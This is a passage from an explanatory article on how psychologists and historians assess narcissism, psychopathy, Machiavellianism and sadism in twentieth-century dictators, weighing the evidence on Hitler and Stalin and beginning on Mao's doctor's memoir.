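# Dark-triad and sadistic traits among twentieth-century dictators

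## What are these traits, and how can a ruler be assessed from a distance?

Dark traits are personality traits that dispose a person to use, disregard or hurt other people. Psychologists mostly study four of them: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. In 2002, Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams proposed grouping the first three as the dark triad. Adding sadism makes the dark tetrad. Biographers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts have attributed one or more of these traits to Adolf Hitler, Joseph Stalin, Mao Zedong, Kim Il-sung and many other twentieth-century dictators. Hardly any of these men sat for a psychological examination, so the attributions rest on at-a-distance assessment, which means judging someone's personality from records, speeches or informants.

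Such attributions often conflate three claims: that a ruler did cruel things, that he had a lasting trait, and that the trait caused the harm done under his rule. The first can be true while the other two are false. A timid official may sign death warrants because he fears for his own position. A sadistic ruler may preside over a famine that his party's economic doctrine would have caused under any leader.

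A dictator is a ruler who holds supreme power and whom no free election can remove. A personalist dictator is also not bound by party, army or court. Nikita Khrushchev was a dictator but not a personalist one, since his colleagues in the Soviet leadership were able to dismiss him in 1964. The definition does not require cruelty. If only murderous rulers counted as dictators, the definition itself would make the share of dictators with dark traits high. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), an essay arguing that malevolent people endanger humanity's long-term future, names Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew among leaders who rose within rather autocratic regimes but enacted relatively beneficial policies.

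### The four traits

Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with entitlement and a need for admiration. A narcissistic colleague, for example, might take credit for a team's work and sulk when nobody praises him. *Further Evidence for the Dark-Ego-Vehicle Principle* quotes a narcissism item from the Short Dark Tetrad, a questionnaire with seven statements per trait: "I know that I am special because people keep telling me so". The standard political example is the personality cult, and Althaus and Baumann take the cults of Hitler, Stalin and Mao as signs of colossal narcissism.

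Machiavellianism is the cynical, strategic manipulation of others for one's own ends. A mild example is staying on good terms with a disliked colleague because he may be useful one day. A Machiavellian political leader might ally with one faction to destroy another, then destroy the ally.

Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of guilt, often with boldness, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. A psychopathic man might borrow a friend's savings, never intending to repay them, and feel nothing when the friend loses his home, or a psychopathic ruler might order an old comrade's execution without remorse. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on how to define and measure dark traits, argues that recklessness should, other things being equal, make power harder to win and keep. Althaus and Baumann therefore worry most about people who are cruel, grandiose and manipulative but control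 their impulses well.

Sadism is taking pleasure in causing or watching the suffering of others. Laughing when a stranger falls over is a mild everyday form. A ruler who has prisoners humiliated in front of him for his own amusement shows the political form. Sadism differs from instrumental cruelty, which is used to gain something else, such as obedience, and is not enjoyed for itself. Even a savage public hanging that frightens a province into silence may be purely instrumental.

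The same act can reflect different traits. A personality cult feeds a ruler's vanity, but it also makes rivals look like traitors, and a cold strategist with no great need for admiration might build one for that reason alone. Inferring a trait from an act therefore always requires further evidence, such as how the ruler behaved when cruelty or flattery gained him nothing.

All four traits are also matters of degree. Many people flatter their superiors and enjoy the minor mishaps of politicians they dislike, but very few, as Althaus and Baumann observe, would enjoy watching someone being tortured or would kill former friends to consolidate power. Words like "psychopath" and "narcissist" require a cut-off, and *What is malevolence?* describes the usual cut-offs as relatively arbitrary. It is therefore better to ask how far above average Stalin was in psychopathy, and compared with which population,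 than to ask whether he was a psychopath.

### When a trait becomes a disorder

A clinical diagnosis of personality disorder requires more than a high score. Under the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the person must have problems with his sense of self or his relationships that have lasted about two years and appear across many situations. These problems must cause "substantial distress or significant impairment" in an important area of life, in the wording quoted by *Personality disorder*, an article on the diagnosis. The manual also excludes patterns explained mainly by social or cultural factors, which expressly include socio-political conflict. This exclusion could matter a good deal for someone who came of age in a civil war or an underground party. Although the manual recognizes that personality varies by degree, clinicians must still decide whether or not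 a person has a disorder, as Swales (2022) explains in *Personality Disorder Diagnoses in ICD-11*.

Only one of the four traits, narcissism, has its own diagnosis in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. The closest diagnosis to psychopathy is antisocial personality disorder, and Machiavellianism has no corresponding diagnosis. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) reports that sadistic personality disorder was listed in an appendix to the DSM in the late 1980s as a candidate for later editions. The manual later dropped it because it seemed too hard to distinguish from antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. Some questionnaires still have a scale for it, including one that researchers have applied to dictators.

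The requirement of distress or impairment makes successful people especially hard to diagnose. In February 2017 a group of mental-health professionals wrote to *The New York Times* that Donald Trump was too unstable to serve as president. Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who wrote the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, replied that Trump might be "a world-class narcissist" but did not meet the criteria. According to Frances, Trump "causes severe distress rather than experiencing it" (quoted in HuffPost, 2017).

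Whatever one thinks of that case, the reasoning applies more strongly to a dictator, who can arrange his surroundings so that his traits do him almost no harm. Subordinates cannot resign, relatives cannot complain, and nobody can refer him to a clinic. However, the ICD-11 counts the inability to sustain close and mutually satisfying relationships as dysfunction, and a man who trusts nobody and has had many of his friends shot is impaired in any ordinary sense of the word. So even if a successful ruler shows no impairment, he may still have some.

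The absence of a diagnosis is weak evidence that a ruler lacked these traits. Clinicians mostly see people who are suffering or were sent by a court. Althaus and Baumann infer that people with official diagnoses are unrepresentative of the most dangerous people with these traits, who have the self-control to stay out of prison and no reason to seek treatment.

### How the traits go together

The traits overlap but do not always occur together, so evidence for one does not establish the others. *Considering sadism in the shadow of the Dark Triad traits* (Bonfá-Araujo, Lima-Costa and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 103 articles, found that sadism correlated 0.58 with psychopathy, 0.43 with Machiavellianism and 0.26 with narcissism, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Lobbestael and colleagues give the same figure for psychopathy and ranges of 0.43 to 0.46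 for Machiavellianism and 0.26 to 0.27 for narcissism. They credit these figures to two meta-analyses, but the second source, *Enthusiastic Acts of Evil* by Kowalski, Di Pierro and colleagues, is a test of one sadism questionnaire on 568 people in Poland and Italy.

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Sadism shares about a third of its variation with psychopathy, but only 7 percent with narcissism. People who score two standard deviations above average on narcissism, roughly the top 2 percent, have an expected sadism score about half a standard deviation above average (2 × 0.26), which is unremarkable. The same calculation for psychopathy gives 1.16 standard deviations. A ruler's vanity, however well documented, is therefore poor evidence that he enjoyed cruelty, and his callousness is better evidence but still far from proof.

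The measured link between psychopathy and sadism depends on whom one studies and how. *Psychopathy and Sadism* (Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.24 in a meta-analysis of 5,161 people in forensic samples, mostly offenders. Among 1,076 German students, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 after correction for measurement error, so high that the questionnaires may be measuring a single thing. Part of the gap probably comes from method. The students rated themselves on scales with similar items, whereas nearly all the forensic studies relied on clinicians' ratings of sexual sadism or on signs such as torture in the crime. Anyone assessing a dead dictator must also infer sadism from acts, so the lower figure seems the safer guide, although results from sexual offenders may not apply to heads of state.

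Because the dark traits all correlate positively, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that they share a common core, the Dark Factor or D. D is the general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or seeking harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, the three tested the idea on nine traits in surveys of more than 2,500 people. In the same article, Zettler compares D to the general factor in intelligence, since people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. On this view, narcissism and sadism are both forms of D, but self-justifying beliefs are most prominent in narcissism and the wish to harm is most prominent in sadism.

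The justifying beliefs matter when assessing dictators because many professed a cause, and they may have been sincere. *What is malevolence?* cites Stalin as someone who probably had elevated dark traits and also repeatedly risked prison and death for communism.

*Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* notes that some psychologists think low honesty and humility, or low agreeableness, explains the common core better than D. Lobbestael and colleagues cite a study in which the best-fitting model had a general factor of antagonism and a separate factor for pleasure in hurting people. The separate factor matters for rulers because a man who enjoys inflicting suffering has a motive to continue once he is secure, unlike a man who is merely indifferent to it.

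Malignant narcissism is the psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg's term for narcissistic disorder combined with antisocial behaviour, paranoia and accepted (ego-syntonic) sadism, meaning that the person endorses his own cruelty and does not find it alien or shameful. Neither the DSM nor the ICD lists malignant narcissism as a diagnosis. The term appeals to writers on dictators because it covers grandiosity, ruthlessness and suspicion in one phrase. That breadth also makes it hard to apply, since a ruler can plainly show two or three of the four components while the others remain in dispute.

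### Four ways of assessing a ruler

Researchers usually measure dark traits by having people describe themselves, but this is seldom possible with politicians. In *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025) found 40 English-language studies of dark traits in real politicians published since 2002. Outside observers supplied some or all of the ratings in 32 of them. Half of the 40 studies concerned the United States, and only three were about named dictators: Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il.

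Psychobiography is the oldest of the four methods in use. Psychobiographers draw on available records, such as letters, memoirs, medical notes and the testimony of people who knew the subject, to write a narrative interpretation of a life, sometimes with a diagnostic label and a forecast. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, compiled a profile of this sort that described Hitler as a "neurotic psychopath" and tried to predict what he might do. A psychobiographer can weigh context and conflicting testimony in a way no questionnaire allows. Because the method produces no scores, however, there is no simple way to check whether two authors agree or to compare rulers.

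Researchers can score a ruler's personality by having an informant, someone who knew him or lived under him, answer a standard personality inventory about him. Studies of dictators have used the Coolidge Axis II Inventory, which has scales for a range of personality disorders, including the discarded diagnosis of sadistic personality disorder. The informant rates a fixed set of statements, and these ratings produce a profile of T scores. Hitler had been dead so long that academics did the rating, which made the method closer to an expert survey.

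A T score is a test score scaled so that the population average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − population mean) ÷ population standard deviation

A T score of 60 is one standard deviation above the average of a comparison group, and a T score of 70 is two. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of people exceed 60 and about 2 percent exceed 70. A T score is not a percentage or the probability that someone has a disorder, and it is only as good as the match between the comparison group and the person being rated. If the group consisted of ordinary people describing themselves, while the dictator was described by an exile who fled him, some of the difference in scores reflects who did the rating.

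In an expert survey, many specialists rate many leaders on the same short form, and the researcher averages their answers into a score for each leader on each trait. In the largest such project that Smith and colleagues describe, the Negative Campaigning Comparative Expert Survey, country specialists rate election candidates around the world on a shortened version of the Dirty Dozen, a brief dark-triad scale. In another, biographers and other experts rate American presidents from Washington to George W. Bush. The great advantage of these surveys is that their scores can be compared across leaders. But the experts base their ratings on their existing overall impression of a leader, which already includes everything they know about how the leader's career turned out.

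Automated speech analysis doesn't need a human rater. It turns a body of text into a count or an index, such as how often a leader uses words that researchers associate with narcissism. Smith and colleagues list one study that applied this method to four American presidents and five Australian prime ministers. Another linguistic study they list analysed tweets about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and so measured the two men's reputations. Dictators' speeches pose a further problem because aides may have drafted them and because boasting on behalf of the nation is part of the genre.

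### The Goldwater Rule

American psychiatrists face an ethical restriction on assessing rulers from a distance that historians do not. In 1964 *Fact* magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. *The Goldwater Rule* (Oquendo, 2016) reports that 2,417 replied and 1,189 of them called him unfit. Some offered specific diagnoses, though they had never met him. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association responded with what became known as the Goldwater Rule, which makes it unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion on a public figure without having examined the person and obtained proper authorisation.

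Psychiatrists still disagree about how broadly the Goldwater Rule applies. Jerrold Post, who made a career of profiling foreign leaders, called its text "a masterpiece of internal contradiction" because the same code of ethics encourages psychiatrists to advise the government and educate the public. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017) reviews the American Psychiatric Association's rulings and finds that the association has mostly read the rule narrowly, as a ban on comments to the media. In 2017 the association's ethics committee accepted profiles for national-security officials, but said that publicly available information alone was not a sufficient basis for them.

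The ethical question is easier for dead subjects. A task force of the association concluded in 1976 that studying the dead raises no grave ethical concern, apart from possible harm to the surviving family of someone who died recently. Studying Stalin and Mao is therefore acceptable. The practical reason for wanting an examination still applies to them, because a clinician working from archives can't ask the subject follow-up questions.

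## What does the record show about Hitler and Stalin?

Hitler and Stalin left behind different kinds of evidence. Hitler disliked paperwork and gave many of his most important orders aloud, so most accounts of his private behaviour come from people who served him, fled him or outlived him. Writers on his character therefore spend much of their effort deciding which witnesses to believe. Stalin read, annotated and signed many documents, and historians have studied thousands of them since the Soviet archives began to open in the early 1990s. His actions are more often clear, so writers argue about his motives.

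### Two wartime studies of Hitler

In the spring of 1943 William Donovan, head of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer what sort of man Hitler was and what he might do if the war turned against him. Langer and his helpers interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler, and collected more than 11,000 pages of excerpts, according to Stein's *Background to A Psychologial Profile of Adolph Hitler by Walter C Langer*. Henry Murray, a personality psychologist at Harvard, wrote a separate report for the OSS, dated October 1943. Both men traced adult character to early childhood, as Freudians did. Neither could meet Hitler or consult German records.

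Murray (1943), in *Analysis of the Personality of Adolph Hitler*, diagnosed Hitler with a "counteractive" personality. In this theory, a timid boy humiliated by a harsh father comes to despise his own weakness and represses it. He builds an ideal self that is his opposite, spends his life trying to prove that he is that self, and attacks in other people the faults he cannot bear in himself. Murray considered this pattern common and, within limits, normal. He thought Hitler had it to an extreme degree, along with every classic symptom of paranoid schizophrenia, but kept some control by using his delusions as propaganda.

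In *Is Hitler mad?*, Cook (2013) updates Murray's diagnosis to narcissistic personality disorder. That label fits Hitler's craving for superiority but leaves out Murray's claim that Hitler had a conscience. Murray believed that Hitler had to keep repressing it and that he suffered anxiety and nightmares after each new cruelty, such as the purge of 1934. He wrote that Hitler, unlike Göring, was "no healthy amoral brute", which comes close to denying that Hitler was a psychopath.

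Langer, in *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, reported that four psychoanalysts had unanimously judged Hitler a hysteric bordering on schizophrenia. A hysteric, in their sense, was a neurotic whose inner conflicts produced physical symptoms and abrupt changes of behaviour but who remained in touch with reality. Langer described a soft, indecisive Hitler who wept over a dead canary, and a brutal "Fuehrer" persona that Hitler could adopt more or less at will before a speech or a decision. Like Murray, Langer believed that the brutality covered an underlying softness and that some moral feeling survived in Hitler.

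Langer's and Murray's reports on Hitler do not independently confirm each other. The title page of Langer's wartime report lists Murray as a collaborator, although Langer's later book about the project does not mention him and Housden (2006), in *An Early Example of Personality Profiling*, considers it possible that the two men worked on parallel projects. The two men also shared at least one mistake. Murray called it certain that Hitler had a Jewish godfather, and Langer guessed that Jewish godparents had supported the young Hitler in Vienna and then turned him out. Binion (2006), in *Hitler and Murray’s Hitler*, says there was no such godfather.

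Binion, a historian who wrote his own psychological study of Hitler, lists more than twenty further errors in Murray's report and blames its sources. Murray knew no German, as Binion discovered when they had lunch. Murray relied on OSS material, translations of Hitler's writings and speeches, and a few books. One was by Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi politician who published conversations with Hitler that Binion regards as made up. Murray also drew conclusions about Hitler's sexuality from about three thousand metaphors in *Mein Kampf*.

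Langer's informants were closer to Hitler but had grudges and ambitions. One was the dissident Nazi Otto Strasser, whose brother Hitler had murdered. Langer took a story of Hitler's extreme sexual masochism from Strasser and made it central to his explanation of Hitler's antisemitism. Housden and Binion both find no good evidence for the story.

The analysts' method made matters worse because it could never overturn their initial diagnosis. Stein quotes Langer's own account, in which they first agreed that Hitler was probably a "neurotic psychopath" and then treated testimony as more reliable the better it fitted that picture. They would therefore have considered someone who remembered Hitler as steady or kind a poor witness.

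Langer's reconstruction of Hitler's childhood is equally circular. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler describes a drunken father beating his wife in a poor household with five children. Because the Hitlers had five children and a father who drank, Langer concluded that Hitler was describing his own home. He then used the passage to corroborate informants he might otherwise have doubted. Langer may still have been partly right. Binion thinks the reliable testimony weighs against the claim that the father was a bully, but Hitler's sister Paula told American interrogators after the war that their father often beat Adolf.

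### What the reports predicted

Langer listed eight ways in which Hitler's career might end, and Murray listed nine. The possibilities included natural death, flight abroad, insanity, capture and Hitler arranging his own murder. Langer called suicide the most plausible. Murray thought the most likely outcomes were some degree of insanity and a dramatic suicide, or death at the front.

Hitler shot himself in Berlin on 30 April 1945. Cook counts this as confirming Murray's prediction. Binion replies that suicide was only one of nine possibilities Murray listed, and that Murray was wrong about both the manner and the reason. Murray had imagined Hitler blowing up a mountain in Bavaria with himself on it, or using a silver bullet, and Langer also expected a dramatic death. Hitler instead died underground, the day after a plain wedding to Eva Braun. Murray had also expected defeat to leave Hitler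 helpless against his repressed conscience, but in the political testament he dictated the day before he died, Hitler showed no guilt and blamed the Jews for the war.

Langer correctly predicted Hitler's suicide, but he did not need a theory about Hitler's childhood to do so. Both reports mention that Hitler had often threatened to kill himself, and he had obvious reason to fear capture by the Russians. Only the prediction about guilt depended on the theory, and it was wrong.

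The other forecasts were about as accurate as an informed journalist's might have been. Langer foresaw that Hitler would appear in public less and less, and Housden finds some truth in Murray's expectation that he would grow lethargic except when planning attacks. Murray also expected others to take over much of the leadership, but Hitler commanded until the last days. Langer thought a military revolt unlikely and Murray found one hard to imagine, but in July 1944 German officers planted a bomb under Hitler's conference table and tried to seize Berlin.

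### Fromm, Waite, Redlich and the historians

Later psychological studies mostly proposed other diagnoses. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm called Hitler "a clinical case of necrophilia", meaning a passion for death and destruction in general. Fromm added narcissism, a semi-autistic childhood and a psychotic side, and Housden questions how anyone like that could have functioned from day to day. The historian Robert Waite diagnosed an Oedipus complex and perhaps borderline personality disorder, and claimed that in trying to destroy the Jews Hitler was trying to destroy his father. The psychiatrist Fritz Redlich studied Hitler's medical history exhaustively and called him a destructive and paranoid prophet, but never settled on a single psychiatric diagnosis.

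Hitler's mother died of cancer in 1907 under the care of a Jewish doctor, Eduard Bloch. Binion argued that Hitler came to blame first Bloch and then all Jews, especially after Germany's defeat in 1918. But Langer reports that Hitler sent Bloch warm postcards after moving to Vienna. Hitler's resentment could have been unconscious, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

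The historian A. J. P. Taylor joked that there were as many Hitlers as people trying to explain him. Waite himself seems to have found Hitler hard to explain. The New York Review of Books noted that he printed a remark on the first page of his book that the causes seem too small for the effects.

Ian Kershaw, who wrote a two-volume life of Hitler, keeps closer to the documents. Housden explains that Kershaw declines to trace Hitler's antisemitism to the shock of being gassed and then learning in hospital of Germany's defeat. Kershaw prefers a more mundane explanation, in which the army employed Hitler as a political agent in Munich and he drifted into counter-revolutionary politics through the job. Kershaw's caution is about where Hitler's hatreds came from, so one can accept it and still ask how narcissistic, manipulative and callous Hitler was as an adult. There is better evidence for that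 than for anything in his childhood.

### Hitler's traits

Hitler's narcissism is well documented, even without the émigrés' accounts. On 23 November 1939 he told his senior commanders that he was, in all modesty, irreplaceable, and that the fate of the Reich depended on him alone, according to notes that the Allies captured and used at Nuremberg. Langer quotes two foreign ambassadors who described him similarly. The French ambassador, André François-Poncet, reported before the war that Hitler thought himself infallible and treated contradiction as a crime against his majesty. The British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, thought that Hitler had grown more convinced of his own greatness over the time Henderson knew him.

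The best alternative explanation is that Hitler was acting. A dictator has good reason to look certain, and Langer noticed that Hitler's rages stopped as soon as his listeners gave in. But Hitler also insisted on his own genius where he seems to have had little to gain politically. When a committee he had appointed to judge art reached verdicts he disliked, he dismissed it and did the judging himself.

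Hitler's diplomacy showed his Machiavellianism. In a speech in Berlin on 26 September 1938, he said the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. The Munich Agreement gave it to him days later, and in March 1939 he occupied Prague. He signed a pact with Stalin in August 1939 and invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. At home, in the summer of 1934, he ordered the shooting of Ernst Röhm, commander of the storm troopers who had helped him to power, largely to win over the army. In the chapter reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, his former press chief Ernst Hanfstaengl recalls that Hitler never told one associate what he had arranged with another.

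However, Hitler lied in pursuit of goals he had published. In *Mein Kampf* he announced the aim of conquering land in the east, and Murray wrote that neither friend nor foe doubted Hitler's devotion to his ideal Germany. A fanatic may deceive people constantly without being cynical about his goal. Hitler was very good at deceit but much less good at the patient calculation that usually goes with it. Murray and Langer both describe weeks of drift and indecision, and Housden agrees that he could be hopelessly indecisive.

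Psychopathy is the hardest of the three dark-triad traits to establish in Hitler. The most damning document is a letter he signed in October 1939, backdated to the first day of the war, authorising doctors to give incurable patients a "mercy death". The programme had gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people by August 1941. But Hitler regarded such patients as a burden on the race, and ideology can make a man callous towards one class of people while leaving his other feelings intact. Bloch, a Jewish refugee with no reason to flatter him, said he had never seen anyone so prostrate with grief as Hitler was when his mother died. Hitler's officers found him brave and reliable in the First World War, and he doesn't seem to have had the long record of petty crime and broken obligations that clinicians look for.

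Bloch's testimony counts against the psychologist Edleff Schwaab's view that Hitler was a psychopath without sentiment for others. There is also little evidence for the opposite view, that Hitler suffered from a bad conscience. Langer took his most vivid evidence for it, a scene in which Hitler wakes shrieking in the night, from Rauschning. Hitler showed no remorse for mass killing, but there is not enough evidence to attribute the whole syndrome to him.

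### Stalin's self-image

The most ambitious psychological account of Stalin is by the American historian Robert Tucker, in *Stalin as Revolutionary* (1973) and *Stalin in Power* (1990). Tucker took his theory from the psychoanalyst Karen Horney, who held that an insecure child may form an idealised image of himself and then spend his adult life defending it. In Tucker's account the young Stalin, with a violent father and an adoring mother, came to see himself as a hero of the revolution and later as Lenin's equal and natural heir. In fact, he had been a secondary figure in the revolution of 1917, and Lenin, near the end of his own life, had turned against him.

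According to Tucker's theory, Stalin could not admit that his image of himself was false, so he concluded that anyone who did not share it must be a secret enemy. Old comrades therefore threatened him even when they had no power, because they remembered a past that contradicted that image. The theory explains why Stalin destroyed so many of the people who had made the revolution with him, even though frightened veterans might have been useful to him alive. But Tucker inferred much of the self-image from the same behaviour he used it to explain, which weakens the theory.

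Some direct evidence suggests that Stalin was vain. In his 1956 speech denouncing Stalin, Nikita Khrushchev revealed that Stalin had edited his own official biography and added praise of himself, including a sentence saying he was entirely free of conceit. But in 1938, when a children's publisher prepared a book of heroic tales about his boyhood, Stalin wrote that it was full of falsehoods and flattery and advised burning it. His adopted son, Artyom Sergeyev, recalled him telling another son that neither of them was Stalin and that Stalin was Soviet power. This is a family memory told decades later, but it is consistent with Stalin seeing his cult partly as an instrument of government. The 1938 letter could also reflect vanity, since Stalin may have objected to the quality of the praise rather than to being praised.

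Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin rejects the childhood part of Tucker's account. In *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014), he argues that beatings were ordinary in the Georgia of the 1880s, and that the young Stalin did well at school, sang in the choir and had several adults who looked after him. Kotkin sees nothing in the early record that marks out a future mass killer. This is a good objection to any theory that traces the terror to Stalin's father, but Stalin could still have been highly narcissistic for other reasons.

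### How Stalin handled his rivals

Stalin's political career provides clearer evidence of Machiavellianism than of the other traits. After Lenin fell ill, Stalin allied himself with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky. By 1926 he had joined Nikolai Bukharin against all three. In 1928 and 1929 he turned on Bukharin and adopted much of the left's programme of rapid industrialisation, which he had previously attacked. He planned such moves in detail in letters he wrote on holiday to his deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov, which were published in 1995. In September 1930 he wrote to Molotov about removing the head of government, Alexei Rykov, and giving Molotov the post.

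Everyone in the Soviet leadership made and broke alliances, including the men who lost. They also had a real disagreement about policy. Peasants were selling the state too little grain in the winter of 1927, and many communists thought Bukharin's gradual approach was failing, so Stalin's reversal may have been partly sincere. But some of his conduct went beyond ordinary faction-fighting. He habitually let allies make the harshest attacks so that he could pose as a moderate, and he was prepared to wait years before finishing off a beaten opponent.

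### The execution lists and the old comrades

During the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, the NKVD, the Soviet political police, sent Stalin lists of prisoners whom a military court was about to try. The lists divided the prisoners into categories, the first to be shot and the second usually to spend ten years in a camp. The court held its hearings, which often lasted a few minutes, only after Stalin and a few colleagues had signed. The 383 surviving lists name roughly 44,000 people, most of them in the first category, and Stalin signed more than 350 of the lists. On one day in 1938 he and Molotov approved the execution of more than 3,000 people.

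These people were only a small part of the total. By its own count, the NKVD shot 681,692 people in those two years, most of them under regional quotas that Stalin approved and often raised when local officials asked for more. The Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who has worked on Stalin's papers for decades, concludes in *Master of the House* (2009) that Stalin personally started, directed and stopped the terror. The lists and quotas largely refute the theory, sometimes suggested by earlier historians, that regional bosses or the police had run out of control.

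The execution lists are less informative about the character of the men who signed them. Molotov signed even more of the lists than Stalin, and Lazar Kaganovich, Kliment Voroshilov and Andrei Zhdanov each signed well over a hundred. A signature is not proof of psychopathy, since it is unlikely that most of the inner circle were psychopaths. Stalin's signature is still stronger evidence of character than theirs, because they had reason to fear what would happen if they refused and he had nobody above him to fear. But it shows only what he was willing to do at a desk, to people he mostly did not know.

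Stalin's treatment of people he knew is more revealing than his treatment of strangers. He had Zinoviev and Kamenev, his allies in the 1920s, shot in August 1936, and Bukharin, whose family had once been close to his, in March 1938. The regime also shot Abel Yenukidze, a friend from the Caucasian underground and godfather to Stalin's second wife, in 1937, and Alexander Svanidze, Stalin's brother-in-law and a friend since youth, in 1941. Khrushchev reported that the regime had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. When General Iona Yakir wrote to affirm his loyalty before his execution, Stalin wrote "scoundrel and prostitute" on the letter.

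Khlevniuk attributes the timing of the terror to Stalin's fear of war. Stalin had watched the Spanish Civil War, in which rebels boasted of a "fifth column" of supporters inside Madrid, and he wanted to kill potential traitors before a German or Japanese attack. Molotov still defended the purges on this ground in conversations with the journalist Felix Chuev in the 1970s and 1980s. The explanation works well for the mass arrests of former kulaks and of national minorities from border regions. It is less convincing for someone like Yenukidze, who is hard to imagine leading a revolt.

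In *Personality and Foreign Policy* (1993), Raymond Birt argues that Stalin had a paranoid personality that shaped his dealings with other states as well as with his own colleagues. Stalin ignored repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941 largely because he suspected the British of trying to trick him into a war. His apparent trust in the pact with Hitler is therefore consistent with paranoia.

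Paranoia competes with psychopathy as an explanation for Stalin's killings. A man who kills his friends because he sincerely believes they have betrayed him may have normal feelings and terrible judgement, but if he knows they are innocent, he lacks something that most people have. Stalin's papers contain evidence for both explanations. He edited indictments and advised on testimony for the show trials, so he must have known that at least some of the charges were invented. Yet Kotkin stresses that Soviet leaders talked about class enemies and capitalist encirclement in private much as they did in public, and Khlevniuk also portrays Stalin as genuinely afraid. Stalin may have believed that his victims were guilty in some general sense, and regarded the specific charges as a way of presenting that guilt.

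Before 1917 Stalin had also given about two decades to a movement that offered little prospect of reward. The tsarist police arrested him repeatedly, and his last exile, in the far north of Siberia, lasted nearly four years. A man who cared only for himself could have found an easier career, and a man as impulsive as the typical criminal psychopath would hardly have lasted. But the underground also suited people who liked danger and conspiracy, and a person can be loyal to a doctrine without feeling affection for anyone in particular. Stalin's long service is therefore good evidence that he believed in communism, but only weak evidence that he felt guilt about what he did for it.

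There is also evidence that Stalin could be warm. He wrote playful letters to his daughter Svetlana when she was small, and friends remembered his distress at the deaths of both his wives. The most quoted remark on the subject is that his first wife's death in 1907 had killed his last warm feelings for people. It comes from Joseph Iremashvili, a former schoolfriend who had become a political opponent and published it in exile 25 years later. Biographers repeat it because it sounds like a turning point, but it is about as unreliable as Rauschning's reported conversations with Hitler.

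Althaus and Baumann, citing a secondary study by the political scientist Betty Glad, write that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and had his victims' loved ones watch. This goes further than the documents above. The archives do contain a January 1939 telegram in which Stalin told regional officials that the party had permitted "physical pressure" in interrogations since 1937. The telegram proves that cruelty was policy, but not whether he enjoyed it.

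The confidence ratings in this table are about whether each man was well above average on the trait, not whether the trait caused the deaths under his rule.

| Ruler and trait | Best evidence | Rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler: narcissism | Captured notes of his 1939 address to commanders; ambassadors' accounts of his belief in his own infallibility | He performed certainty because his authority depended on it | High |
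| Hitler: psychopathy | Signed authorisation for killing disabled patients; no remorse in his final testament | Racial ideology made him callous towards particular groups; he grieved deeply for his mother | Moderate for callousness, low for the full syndrome |
| Hitler: Machiavellianism | Broken treaties; the killing of Röhm; secrecy among associates (memoir) | He was a sincere fanatic who lied tactically, and was often indecisive | Moderate to high |
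| Stalin: narcissism | Praise he added to his own biography; hostility to comrades who remembered his modest early role | He used his cult as a tool of government and sometimes cut flattery | Moderate |
| Stalin: psychopathy | Signed execution lists; the killing of old friends and relatives by marriage | Fear of war and treason; sincere communism; paranoia | Moderate to high for callousness, low for impulsiveness |
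| Stalin: Machiavellianism | Successive alliances of the 1920s; letters to Molotov planning the removal of colleagues | Real disputes over policy, in a party where everyone schemed | High |

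## What does the record show about Mao and Kim Il-sung?

Mao's biographers have a memoir by his doctor, many party documents and several long biographies, but they disagree about which of these to trust. Kim Il-sung's biographers have almost no evidence of how he behaved in private and rely mainly on what he and his colleagues told Soviet diplomats.

### The doctor's memoir

Li Zhisui, Mao's personal physician, moved to the United States in the 1980s and published *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* in 1994. He describes Mao as vain, suspicious, promiscuous and without feeling for anyone. ChinaFile's *Unmasking the Monster*, a review of the memoir, concludes that Li's Mao is a dangerous psychopath.

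Li kept forty volumes of notes between 1954 and 1966 but burned them at the start of the Cultural Revolution, when Red Guards were ransacking the homes of Mao's staff. He began again from memory in 1977. Yet the published book quotes long conversations word for word, some from about forty years earlier. Its editor, Anne Thurston, received a very disordered manuscript. In *Mao's Doctor Knew Too Much*, Jenne (2026) describes Thurston's job as closer to arranging note cards into a plausible story than to editing. The translator, Tai Hung-chao, suggested that the publisher had pushed for more salacious material.

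Three of Mao's former staff signed a rebuttal saying that Li became Mao's doctor only in 1957, three years later than he claimed, and so could not have seen some of the events he describes. But photographs show Li beside Mao on many occasions. Jenne writes that the political scientist Frederick Teiwes, who examined the memoir more thoroughly than any other scholar, could find only one piece of new political information in it. This suggests that Li invented little about public events.

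As Mao's doctor, Li was well placed to know about Mao's sleep, drugs, infections and treatment of the people around him, but less so about what Mao felt. His judgment that Mao was "devoid of human feeling" came from a frightened employee who, by his own account, had lost all faith in Mao by 1959.

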